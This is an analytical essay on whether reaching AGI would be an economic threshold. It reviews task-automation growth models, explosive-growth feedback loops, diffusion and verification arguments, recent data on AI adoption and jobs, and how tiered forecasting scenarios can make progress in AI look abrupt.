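Aghion and colleagues built a model for this question. Output comes from a large number of tasks. People do each task until someone automates it, and machines do it from then on. The important number is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and no amount of one can fully replace another. A hospital with unlimited diagnoses still needs somebody to lift the patients. The formula is

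Y = A (∫ X_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

where X_i is the amount of task i that gets done. The same parameter ρ described how well labor could replace computing power in AI research.

When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and output is A divided by the average of 1/X over all the tasks. In an economy with 100 tasks, one worker on each, and A equal to 1, every X is 1, so output is 1. If machines can then do 50 of the tasks in unlimited quantities for free, 1/X falls to zero for those tasks, the average falls to a half, and output doubles. When the 50 displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has two workers, the average falls to a quarter, and output is four times its original level.

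If machines do a share s of the tasks for free and the workers move to the rest, output can rise to at most (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times its original level, or (1 − s)^(−2) when σ is 0.5. If the workers can't move, perhaps because they lack the skills, the exponent is −σ/(1 − σ), which is closer to zero, so the ceiling is lower. The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of the original output.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.5, workers stay | σ = 0.3, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers stay |
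|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 27 | 2.7 |
| 95% | 400 | 20 | 72 | 3.6 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 100 | 720 | 7.2 |
| 100% | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling | no ceiling |

The ceiling rises smoothly, with no jump at 90% or 99% automation. With σ at 0.5 and workers who move to the remaining tasks, it quadruples each time the human share of tasks halves, whether from 50% to 25% or from 1% to 0.5%. This supports a gradual reading of AGI, on which the economy changes progressively as machines take over more tasks, and most of the change could come before they can do everything. At 90% automation, the ceiling already allows a hundredfold increase in output, which would take the world economy more than 130 years at Bostrom's figure of one doubling every 20 years.

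The same formula can also be read as implying a threshold at full automation. As long as people have to do any of the tasks, the ceiling is finite, and an economy that has reached it can grow only as fast as people get better at the tasks they still do. Full automation removes the ceiling. Which reading matters more depends on what counts as transformative change. A very large rise in output doesn't require full automation, but in this model, growth that is never limited by human work requires it.

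The speed of automation matters as well as its extent. Aghion and colleagues work through a case in which firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. If that fraction is 1% and σ is 0.5, the economy settles into ordinary growth of 2% a year. Machines do 90% of tasks after about 230 years and get ever closer to 100%, yet the owners of capital still receive only about a third of all income. The reason is Baumol's cost disease. As machine-made goods get cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, and the slow human tasks take up more of the economy. Food is essential, for example, but agriculture has shrunk to a small part of GDP as machines have made food far cheaper to grow.

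If tasks are easier to substitute, the threshold comes earlier. When σ is 1, Aghion and colleagues find that output can become infinite in finite time while people still do some of the work. If population is constant and machines do the same share, a, of the tasks in production and in research, growth explodes when a/(1 − a) exceeds β, the number in Jones's equation for how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, a common estimate for the whole economy, the threshold is 75% of tasks. Full automation is therefore the threshold only if tasks are complements. Most economists think they are, because otherwise making any one task infinitely productive would make the whole economy infinitely rich.

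### Work and wages after full automation

*We Won't be Missed* (2025), a chapter by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, covers the far end of the table. He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of work, including physical work, with some finite amount of computing power. He also assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit. AGI in this sense makes it possible to automate everything, but doing so may not be worth the cost.

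Restrepo therefore divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as logistics, science and energy production, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. The economy can grow without more supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts. He proves that machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, perhaps with people working alongside them, while some supplementary work may stay entirely human. If only people did a bottleneck task, the amount done would stay fixed while everything else grew, and the task would become so valuable that it would be worth using computing power to do it.

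If all work is bottleneck work, output ends up as

Y = A (Q + H)

where Q is total computing power and H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers. Before AGI, computing power and human skill multiply each other, so each is worth little without the other. Afterwards they simply add. Suppose H is 10 and Q grows from 10 to 1,000, with A equal to 1. Output rises from 20 to 1,010. Workers still produce 10, so their share of income falls from a half to about 1%.

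Wages don't fall to zero, because computing power is scarce and a worker saves some of it. But a worker can't earn more than the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job, so wages stop rising with output. This holds for supplementary work too. If therapists became expensive enough, it would be profitable to replace them with machines, even if the machines needed a lot of extra computing power to make up for the lack of human contact.

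Automation might take a long time to spread through the whole economy. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and a 2023 figure of 10^21 for all the world's computers. By those estimates, eight billion brains have 80,000 to 8 million times as much computing power as the world's computers, which would have to double their total 16 to 23 times to match them. Raw computing power may be the wrong standard, since a machine might need much more or much less than a brain to do the same job.

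Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before AGI, although some would lose. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce things in the old way, so a competitive market has to pay them, in total, at least what they would earn there. Wages adjust gradually if computing power limits automation. But if the limit is what AI can do, each advance can cut the pay of a whole occupation at once, because firms already have the hardware to use it.

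In *Discussion*, a published comment on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less sure that workers gain. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, and wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. Owners of AI might also become powerful enough to pay workers less than they contribute. People in the no-AI zone would also have to outbid data centers for land and energy, a weakness Restrepo acknowledges.

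Thompson and colleagues also think that Restrepo's definition of AGI demands more than his argument needs. Nobody would watch machines play sports in place of athletes, but the economy can grow without more athletes. They suggest counting AI as AGI once it can do a set of tasks sufficient for output to grow without limit. This threshold suits the pivotal-threshold argument better than "every task", because AI could meet it even if people still want other people to do a few jobs.

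In Restrepo's model, growth stays steady rather than exploding, even when AI also does the science. Output then grows at (1 + 1/β) times the growth rate of computing power, so if β is 3 and computing power grows by 30% a year, output grows by 40% a year, far faster than any economy has grown over a long period. Growth stays steady because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, so a richer economy in his model doesn't build chips any faster.

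### How long would the weak links last?

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) use American history to estimate how quickly the human bottlenecks, which they call weak links, might disappear. They find that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit of automation comes from this difference. A firm switches a task to a machine when the machine costs the same as a worker, so it gains almost nothing at first, but from then on the task improves at the machine's pace. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

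Two of their calculations show how much weak links can limit gains in GDP. Software is about 2% of GDP, and if it became infinitely productive, GDP would rise by about 2% with σ at 0.5, and by less with their preferred value of 0.3. They then suppose that AI does all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, with infinite productivity. At σ = 0.3, GDP rises by less than a fifth. The gain is so small partly because the calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks, doubling the labor there, the same formula would give a rise of about 48%.

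Jones and Tonetti also simulate a future in which automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. When they fit the model to American business as a whole, growth rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. When they assume instead that every machine in the economy improves as fast as machines in the computer industry have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

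In the slow case, the long-run growth rate is 19% a year, but the economy takes a very long time to get anywhere near it. Jones and Tonetti also run versions in which machines eventually do every task, which end in explosive growth, and versions in which people always keep 3% of tasks, which end in growth close to zero. For about 75 years, the growth figures would be too similar to show which version was happening, so decades of ordinary growth would be weak evidence against an eventual explosion.

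These numbers are preliminary and rely on ChatGPT's estimates of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked it to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in different years, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people in business as a whole falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

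A larger problem is that both simulations base the pace of automation on the past. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. Cunningham criticizes economists who predict modest effects for the same reason. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also attributes most of the disagreement to weak links. The two sides mostly agree that growth would explode once the last weak link was gone, as it does in Jones and Tonetti's model too, but they disagree about when that will happen. American data since 1950 can't settle the timing, because they include no machine that learns new kinds of work as broadly as AGI would.

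Complementary tasks may not protect human work forever. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which production generates data, and the data make more tasks automatable. The economy eventually becomes fully automated, even though labor and capital are complements at any given moment. If people also save and invest, output in the model can become infinite in finite time.

### Feedback between AI and the economy

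Growth could also speed up AI development. AI raises output, and a richer economy can spend more on the chips and research that improve AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with a technological one, in which progress in one field of research, such as software, makes research in other fields more productive. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

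This matters because several weak loops can add up to a strong one. Suppose a 10% improvement in software leads to a further 7% through faster software research, then 4.9%, and so on. The gains shrink each time and add up to about 33%. Now suppose the same 10% also produces another 4% through higher revenue and better hardware. The second gain is then 11%, the third is 12.1%, and they keep growing, which neither loop could achieve alone. So even if the returns to software research are too low for a software-driven explosion, the wider economy could make up the difference.

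Davidson and colleagues fit a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. When AI does all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a mathematical singularity within six years. The fastest simulation by Jones and Tonetti takes about 40 years. The results probably differ mainly because Davidson and colleagues assume that software research is already fully automated, while Jones and Tonetti have machines take over tasks at a pace based on history. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change their result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, but the two sides disagree about whether it will.

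*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that the economic loop already works at the scale of firms and could speed up AI progress without a large effect on the whole economy. An AI company that earns more can buy more chips, even if national growth stays at 2%.

### Robots, energy and land

Both Restrepo and Cunningham include physical work in their definitions of AGI. An AI that matched people only at cognitive work would automate only some tasks, as in the intermediate rows of the bottleneck table. If cognitive tasks were half of all tasks, output could rise to at most four times its original level with σ at 0.5, and 2.7 times with σ at 0.3. Raising output further would require robots. AGI could help design them, but somebody would still have to build the factories, and then the robots, in very large numbers.

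*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds Moravec's paradox to Restrepo's equations. The paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that some tasks people do easily, such as walking over rough ground or handling a soft object, are hard for machines. If computing power grows without limit, people keep a place in essential work only if at least one essential physical task cannot be automated with any amount of computing power. This is a demanding condition, because tasks that need very large amounts would still be automated eventually. If computing power levels off, people may keep many physical jobs that machines could in principle do, because automating them would take too much of the available computing power.

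Computing power might well level off, or at least grow more slowly. Thompson and colleagues note that the performance of general-purpose processors improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits, because their parts are also approaching the size of atoms. Between 2014 and 2023, more efficient hardware increased the computing power for language models by a factor of 45, but most of the growth came from spending more money, and spending can't outgrow the economy forever. Better algorithms helped as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have, so slower progress in chips would matter less if AI could keep improving the algorithms.

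Energy, land and minerals are harder for software to replace. Cunningham accepts that they must eventually limit growth, and Thompson and colleagues give the example of rare-earth minerals, which no amount of labor can produce from nothing. The limit again depends on the elasticity, σ. If fixed resources account for 5% of the economy's costs and everything else becomes a thousand times more plentiful, output still rises about 700-fold when σ is 1. When σ is 0.5, output can never rise more than 20-fold, however plentiful everything else becomes, and when σ is 0.3 the limit is 3.6-fold.

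Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy, which would raise these limits. Even without that, a 20-fold rise in output would easily count as transformative if it came within a decade or two, since the world economy would need about 86 years to achieve it at its present doubling time. A 3.6-fold rise would take only 37 years at that rate, so if resources are that hard to replace, they could keep AGI from having an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

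## Why might reaching AGI change little at first?

Growth models describe what an economy could produce once machines can do the work, but firms might take a long time to adopt them. This delay is central to the best-known argument that AGI would change little at first, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). OpenAI had just released its model o3, which several commentators were calling AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that no level of capability has special significance, and that businesses and governments have no reason to act differently the day after a company announces it has built AGI, by whatever definition.

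They do think AI is important. Their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan called AI transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. So they may well accept that transformative change is coming, but they deny that it will come quickly or that any event in a laboratory will set it off.

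### Why AGI is unlike a nuclear weapon

AI companies treat AGI as a goal the way the Manhattan Project treated the bomb. Narayanan and Kapoor think the bomb made sense as a goal for two reasons that don't apply to AGI. The explosion made it obvious that the bomb worked, and the bomb affected the world at once, helping to end a war and then reordering world politics.

Some argue that AGI would not transform the economy immediately, because AI changes an economy only when people adopt it. People have to build products around the model, train staff, reorganize work, and settle the laws and norms that govern its use. This process, called diffusion, took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. Even during the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year, and it was remarkable because it continued for so long.

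The economic historian Paul David explained the delay for electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one big engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which let owners arrange the machines in the order of the work. Rearranging them often required a new factory. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899 and about half by 1920. Manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s, four decades after the first central power stations opened.

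AGI might also give no lasting advantage to the country that builds it first. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones in 2025, and they expect models and know-how to keep spreading quickly between countries. If the benefits take decades to arrive, a lead of months is worth little, and the country that is better at putting AI to use will gain more.

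Their argument about danger separates an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They think discussions of AGI often confuse the two. For example, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" partly by abilities, such as proving theorems, and partly by permissions, such as being allowed to order materials or direct experiments. They think a more capable AI need not be more powerful, because people decide which permissions it gets. This depends on people continuing to withhold permissions when granting them would be profitable.

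The diffusion argument has an exception for misuse, which Kapoor and Narayanan stated in their newsletter in May 2026. Someone who uses AI for a cyberattack doesn't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator. The harm depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, so it could arrive much sooner than the economic benefits.

### Would anyone notice?

*AGI is not a milestone* sorts definitions of AGI into three kinds and argues that each has a fatal flaw. Some, such as OpenAI's 2018 definition, concern the system's effect on the world, which nobody can test in a laboratory because it depends on what society allows. For example, an AI can't do the whole job of a medical researcher unless people let it run experiments on patients. Other definitions concern the system's internal workings, which are hard to observe. The rest rely on test scores, which developers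 can raise without making the system useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could recognize AGI only after seeing what it had done. They ask why, if AGI is so momentous, there should be any doubt about its arrival. But the Industrial Revolution was momentous, and people living through it couldn't have named the year it began. In the models of automated research, too, crossing the threshold makes little visible difference for years. The difficulty of recognizing AGI is a good reason not to base a policy or a contract on its announcement, but it is weak evidence that crossing the threshold would have small effects.

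So the argument depends mainly on diffusion, and the obvious question is whether AGI would diffuse like electricity.

### An AI that can do the whole job

The electric motor did one thing, so factory owners had to rebuild their factories to arrange workers and machines around it. An AI that could do everything an office worker does might need no such rebuilding, because it could read the same emails, use the same software and ask colleagues the same questions. Firms already know how to take on a new employee, which takes weeks or months rather than decades.

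The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the debate to whether AI can cover the full range of human ability. If it can, it is "almost tautological" that no jobs will be left for people; otherwise, some will remain. He also suggests that a company could close gaps in AI's abilities by paying people to be recorded doing a task and adding the recordings to the next round of training.

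This weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments. They say that as machines take over some tasks, people move to others, but that works only while there are other tasks to move to. Still, theahura's argument is about where automation ends, while Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly talking about how long it takes. Theahura's argument also isn't quite a tautology, since people may keep some jobs because customers want a person or the law requires one.

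Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" of AI as a drop-in replacement for workers. They point out that AI can be general while the work of making it useful is specific to each field. When they wrote in 2025, nobody had released a useful agent (an AI that carries out a multi-step task by itself) for booking travel, although the task is trivial for a person. An employer also knows roughly what to expect from a qualified accountant, including the kinds of mistakes accountants make and who pays for them, but has no such experience with a new AI.

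Even so, AI that can do whole jobs would remove a large part of the delay. Most of the steps in David's account of electrification were physical, and an AI that does office work over the internet needs no new building. Trust, permission and liability would still cause some delay, but there is no strong reason to think they always take decades to settle, so the speed of electrification is not a good forecast for AGI.

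### People fill the gaps

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, gives a more general reason to doubt thresholds. At any point, people will be doing whatever AI can't yet do. When AI takes over a task, people carry on with the rest. The work gets faster, but there is no single moment when AI replaces the people doing it.

Suppose a project has 100 steps that must be done one after another. A person takes an hour to do each step, and an AI takes 36 seconds, a hundredth of the time.

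| Steps the AI does | Time for the project | Speed compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 hours | 1 |
| 50 | 50.5 hours | 2 |
| 90 | 10.9 hours | 9 |
| 95 | 6.0 hours | 17 |
| 99 | 2.0 hours | 50 |
| 100 | 1 hour | 100 |

The last step doubles the speed, but the project was already 50 times faster than before. If AI takes over the steps one at a time, its impact rises smoothly, with most of the speedup spread over many separate advances.

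But AI may not take over the last ten steps one at a time, because they might all be hard for the same reason. For example, they might all require learning new skills from experience. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AGI is not a milestone* notes that a system built like o3 can't do this unless its developers train it again. Many jobs probably depend on that ability. If a single advance supplied it, the AI could go from 90 steps to 100 in one release, and the project would run 11 times faster.

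Automating the last step matters even more when that step would otherwise wait for a person. If the person responsible takes a day to start it, the project takes 26 hours when the AI does 99 steps and one hour when it does all 100.

Across the whole economy, these jumps would partly average out. Some of the last human steps remain because AI lacks an ability, and others because a doctor has to sign a form or a customer wants to talk to a person. No single advance in AI would remove all of these, so different industries would lose their last human steps in different years. Ngo's argument is stronger for the economy as a whole than for a single industry, and weakest for an industry where nearly all the remaining steps need the same missing skill. Software development and AI research might be such industries.

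### Who checks the work?

Even if AI can do every step, someone may still want to check the result. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will become the main limit on growth. The cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing power and accumulated knowledge increase, but the cost of checking the result is tied to human time, which doesn't become more plentiful. This widens the gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check.

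The time people spend checking an AI's work limits how much more they can produce. Suppose a report takes eight hours to write and one hour to check. Once an AI does the writing, only the hour of checking remains, so the same staff can produce nine times as many reports. They can't exceed that, however good the AI gets, until checking takes less time. If checking takes four hours, the limit is threefold. In general, the limit is the total time for doing and checking the work divided by the time for checking.

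Catalini and colleagues think this explains which uses of AI spread first. People can judge a chat reply, an image or a few lines of code in seconds. Longer and riskier tasks are harder to judge, and the number of people who can judge them well may shrink. Experts learn to spot mistakes by doing routine work early in their careers, and firms are automating that work. Experts also help train their own replacements when they write down what they know.

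There are several ways around the limit. Computers can mechanically check some kinds of work, such as mathematical proofs written in a suitable language. An AI can check another AI's work, though Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may share blind spots. Firms check only samples and results of their human employees' work and rely on insurance for the rest, and they could do the same with AI. If staff check one report in ten, the ninefold limit becomes ninetyfold.

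A firm can also skip the checking. Suppose checking a document costs $50, and 2% of documents contain a serious error that costs the firm $1,000 and other people $4,000. Skipping the check saves the firm $50 and loses it $20 on average, so the firm comes out ahead. But the average loss to everyone, including the firm, is $100, so society loses more than the firm saves on checking. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push firms toward this kind of deployment, which would produce a "Hollow Economy" with high measured output and much less real value.

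Verification is therefore a doubtful reason to expect little change, since it limits AI's benefits but may not stop firms from deploying it quickly. Catalini and colleagues agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that the exact point of human parity doesn't matter, yet in February 2026 they expected AI to transform the world economy within 12 to 24 months. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to have strong incentives not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, and cite self-driving cars as an example. Both could be right about different industries. A car crash is visible and the company usually pays for it, whereas a subtly wrong report may never be traced to anyone. Liability law therefore affects how fast AI spreads as well as how safely.

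### AI companies don't have to wait

An AI company can use a new model in its own research without approval from customers or outside regulators, and its staff understand the technology better than most other users do. If diffusion is slow mainly because organizations are slow to change, it should be fastest in AI research.

AI already seems to be speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers on average ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Research progress seems to have sped up too, though not eightfold, since code is only an input to research. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) recounts METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as before. METR attributed about 80% of that acceleration to help from AI, with substantial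 uncertainty.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. He expects automating AI research to produce so much progress in one year that, by 2030, AI will at least equal the best human experts in every field.

Narayanan and Kapoor conceded part of this in 2025. They doubted that AI could speed up AI research without limit, but said they could be wrong, and that recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) might produce "some discontinuities in impact" even if wider diffusion stayed slow. They wanted early warning systems for it, and added that definitions of AGI don't capture this risk because AGI and recursive self-improvement need not arrive together, as the models of automated research also imply. There could still be a threshold at some point other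 than AGI.

Faster research would still leave obstacles in the rest of the economy. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists what remains after a model improves: court cases, regulation, legal compliance, old computer systems, cultural adjustment and political opposition. A more capable AI could help with some of these, for example by connecting itself to an old database, but it would have a harder time speeding up a court case.

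How much slow adoption protects against sudden change depends on the kind of delay. If firms always use ten-year-old AI, and AI companies make a decade of progress in one year, firms will get that progress ten years late but still within one year. A fixed lag postpones a sudden change without making it gradual. For the change to be gradual, there has to be a limit on how much new technology organizations can absorb each year. Narayanan and Kapoor believe there is such a limit, but the history of electricity supports it only indirectly, because electric motors did not make a decade of progress in one year.

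Their position shifted a little in 2026, mostly in emphasis. In the July keynote, Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. He still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, and said he was not losing sleep over the possibility. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organization that will measure progress toward recursive self-improvement, among other things. They still expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit the transformation more than progress in capabilities does.

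Kapoor and colleagues have also begun testing whether AI can do open-ended research, where nobody can simply look up or compute the right answer. In the first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between this kind of work and tasks with checkable answers, where AI has improved very quickly. Patel bases his confidence largely on checkable tasks. If AI research turns out to be mostly checkable, his forecast becomes much more plausible, and the exception in Narayanan's "unless and until" could become more important than the general claim it qualifies.

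### Use, productivity and jobs in 2025 and 2026

People have taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated that about 55% of American adults under 65 were using it by August 2025, less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. By their figures, about 20% were using personal computers three years after IBM launched its first one, and about 30% were using the internet at a similar stage. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's lead, since a chatbot needs no new equipment. A talk to historians in the newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026) nonetheless described people as adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

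Firms have been slower to adopt AI. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from under 4% in the fall of 2023 to about 10% in August 2025. The survey counts every firm equally, whatever its size, so the share of workers at firms that use AI must be higher. It also doesn't distinguish firms that have reorganized around AI from those where someone uses a chatbot to draft advertisements.

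Early chatbots had small effects on productivity. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. They found that chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average, and they detected no effect on earnings or hours. However, those chatbots, from 2023 and 2024, could do much less than today's agents.

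National economic figures also looked ordinary in the spring of 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a summary by the journalist Derek Thompson, in which GDP growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, concedes that Kapoor and Narayanan are probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market in 2035.

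Average growth so far is weak evidence about how fast AI that can do a whole job would spread. Electricity had hardly affected factories four years after the first power stations opened. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth picked up only around 1995, more than twenty years after the first microprocessor. If AI follows the same course, we would expect no visible effect on growth yet. We would also expect none if AI that can do a whole job spreads faster, because nearly all the data come from AI that couldn't. Testing whether it does spread faster would require data from firms that have it.

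AI may already be affecting employment. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to Axios's article *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

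The 1.5 million figure, about 1% of all American jobs, is a comparison with a trend that might have ended anyway. The timing is also hard to explain by AI alone, because the decline began only five months after ChatGPT came out, when very few firms were using AI in production. Interest rates had just risen from near zero to about 5%, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Either could have started the decline, and AI could have prolonged it.

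Firms may be hiring little without laying people off because they are waiting to see what AI can do, but firms also stop hiring when they are worried about the economy. Comparing workers within the same firm helps to separate these explanations, since a rise in interest rates affects the whole firm. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen did this with payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, after adjusting for changes affecting each firm as a whole. That makes AI a more likely cause of some of the missing jobs, at least for young workers, but we can't tell from this how many of the 1.5 million would exist without AI.

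## Are the steps between levels in AI scenarios too abrupt?

Employment figures can only show the effects of AI that already exists, so to ask people about AI that nobody has built yet, forecasters usually describe a few ranked levels, such as slow, moderate and rapid progress, and ask which one to expect. This gives people with very different ideas of "AGI" the same thing to forecast, and a government can prepare for three futures more easily than for hundreds. But each level tends to describe a very different world from the one below it, so AI seems to jump from one to the next. The jump could come from the technology itself or from how the forecaster defined the levels.

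### What separates one level from the next

The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed experts since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel (LEAP) of 339 experts, with 40% of places for computer science, 35% for policy, 15% for industry and 10% for economics. The institute also asks the same questions of members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments.

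One LEAP question describes three scenarios for what AI can do at the end of 2030, regardless of whether anyone uses it. An ability counts if some AI system has it, works about as reliably as a human professional, and costs no more.

| Ability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | About half of 8-hour jobs | Almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
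| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely a new solution to a hard problem | Fast but incremental advances, with human assistants | Years of work in days, weeks or months |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers would accept, with normal editing | Novels of Pulitzer Prize quality |
| Driving | No car that can drive everywhere | Cars that can go anywhere a human driver can | Cars 99.9% safer than human drivers, even off-road |
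| Housework | Coffee and dishwashing in some homes, slowly and with some help | The same in any American home, as fast as most people | The same in any home in the world, plus plumbing repairs |

A LEAP level is therefore a bundle of abilities that all improve together.

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Levels of AGI*, which instead ranks AI systems against people. An "emerging" system equals or slightly outdoes an unskilled person. A "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outdoes everyone. A general system earns a level by meeting its standard on most cognitive tasks, while narrow systems such as chess programs are rated separately. Because the steps are based on differences between people, they don't show how long an AI would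 take to get from one level to the next.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, arranges five scenarios along two axes, the speed of AI progress and how few organizations control the most advanced systems. In "The Plateau", good training data runs out, AI agents keep failing at long tasks, and investors lose interest. In "Big AI", agents become highly capable but still need human oversight, and a few American companies dominate. The other scenarios cover geopolitical competition and a rapid takeoff driven by self-improving AI. Only the speed axis is a ranking, so two scenarios can differ greatly without either being more advanced.

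These scenarios are year-by-year stories, so they show more of the path than LEAP's snapshots of 2030. But a single event can still decide the outcome. "The Plateau" splits into two endings in 2027, when a leading company trains a model with five times as much computing power as any previous public model. In one ending, the gains are modest and AI stocks crash. In the other, the model works reliably for long periods, a rival has a similar one within four months, and criminals are soon using uncensored copies for automated hacking.

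### How a list of levels can create a jump

Abilities that share a level may arrive years apart. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to meet LEAP's standards in the following years:

| Ability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 2026 | 2027 | 2029 |
| Research | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Housework | 2030 | 2036 | 2043 |

At the end of 2030, programming is at the rapid level, research at the moderate level and housework at the slow level. The best single description is "moderate", although it fits only research. A year later research also reaches the rapid level, so two of the three abilities are now there and the best description becomes "rapid". The description of the whole world has moved up a level in a year, although only research changed and robots that can fix the plumbing are still 12 years away.

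LEAP's panelists expected this kind of unevenness. Robotics was the limitation they agreed on most, and one of them predicted rapid progress in most fields but only moderate progress in robots. AI could instead progress faster in mathematics than in other fields. Murphy and colleagues asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems of which mathematicians had solved only one. The median expert gave this a 20% chance by 2030 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025) and a 60% chance by 2040. A solution would go well beyond the research ability in the slow scenario, but it would be little evidence of when a robot will be able to load a dishwasher.

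Google DeepMind's levels have a similar problem because an AI must match the median skilled adult at "most" cognitive tasks to count as competent. If there were only ten such tasks, an AI that was slightly better than the median at six and hopeless at the other four would count as competent. An AI that was among the best in the world at five and slightly below the median at the other five would count only as emerging, although most employers would prefer it.

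Leaving out the states between levels also makes it hard to tell whether the effects of AI occur suddenly at a threshold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expects Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. These forecasts fit a steady rise in losses as AI improves, but they also fit losses that stay near $46 billion until AI acquires one crucial skill and then rise sharply. Someone who thinks of the top level as AGI could easily conclude that reaching AGI causes the extra $24 billion, even though most of it might come earlier.

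This is a serious problem for pivotal-threshold arguments based on such forecasts, because comparing the top level with the bottom one can't show that crossing any particular level is what matters.

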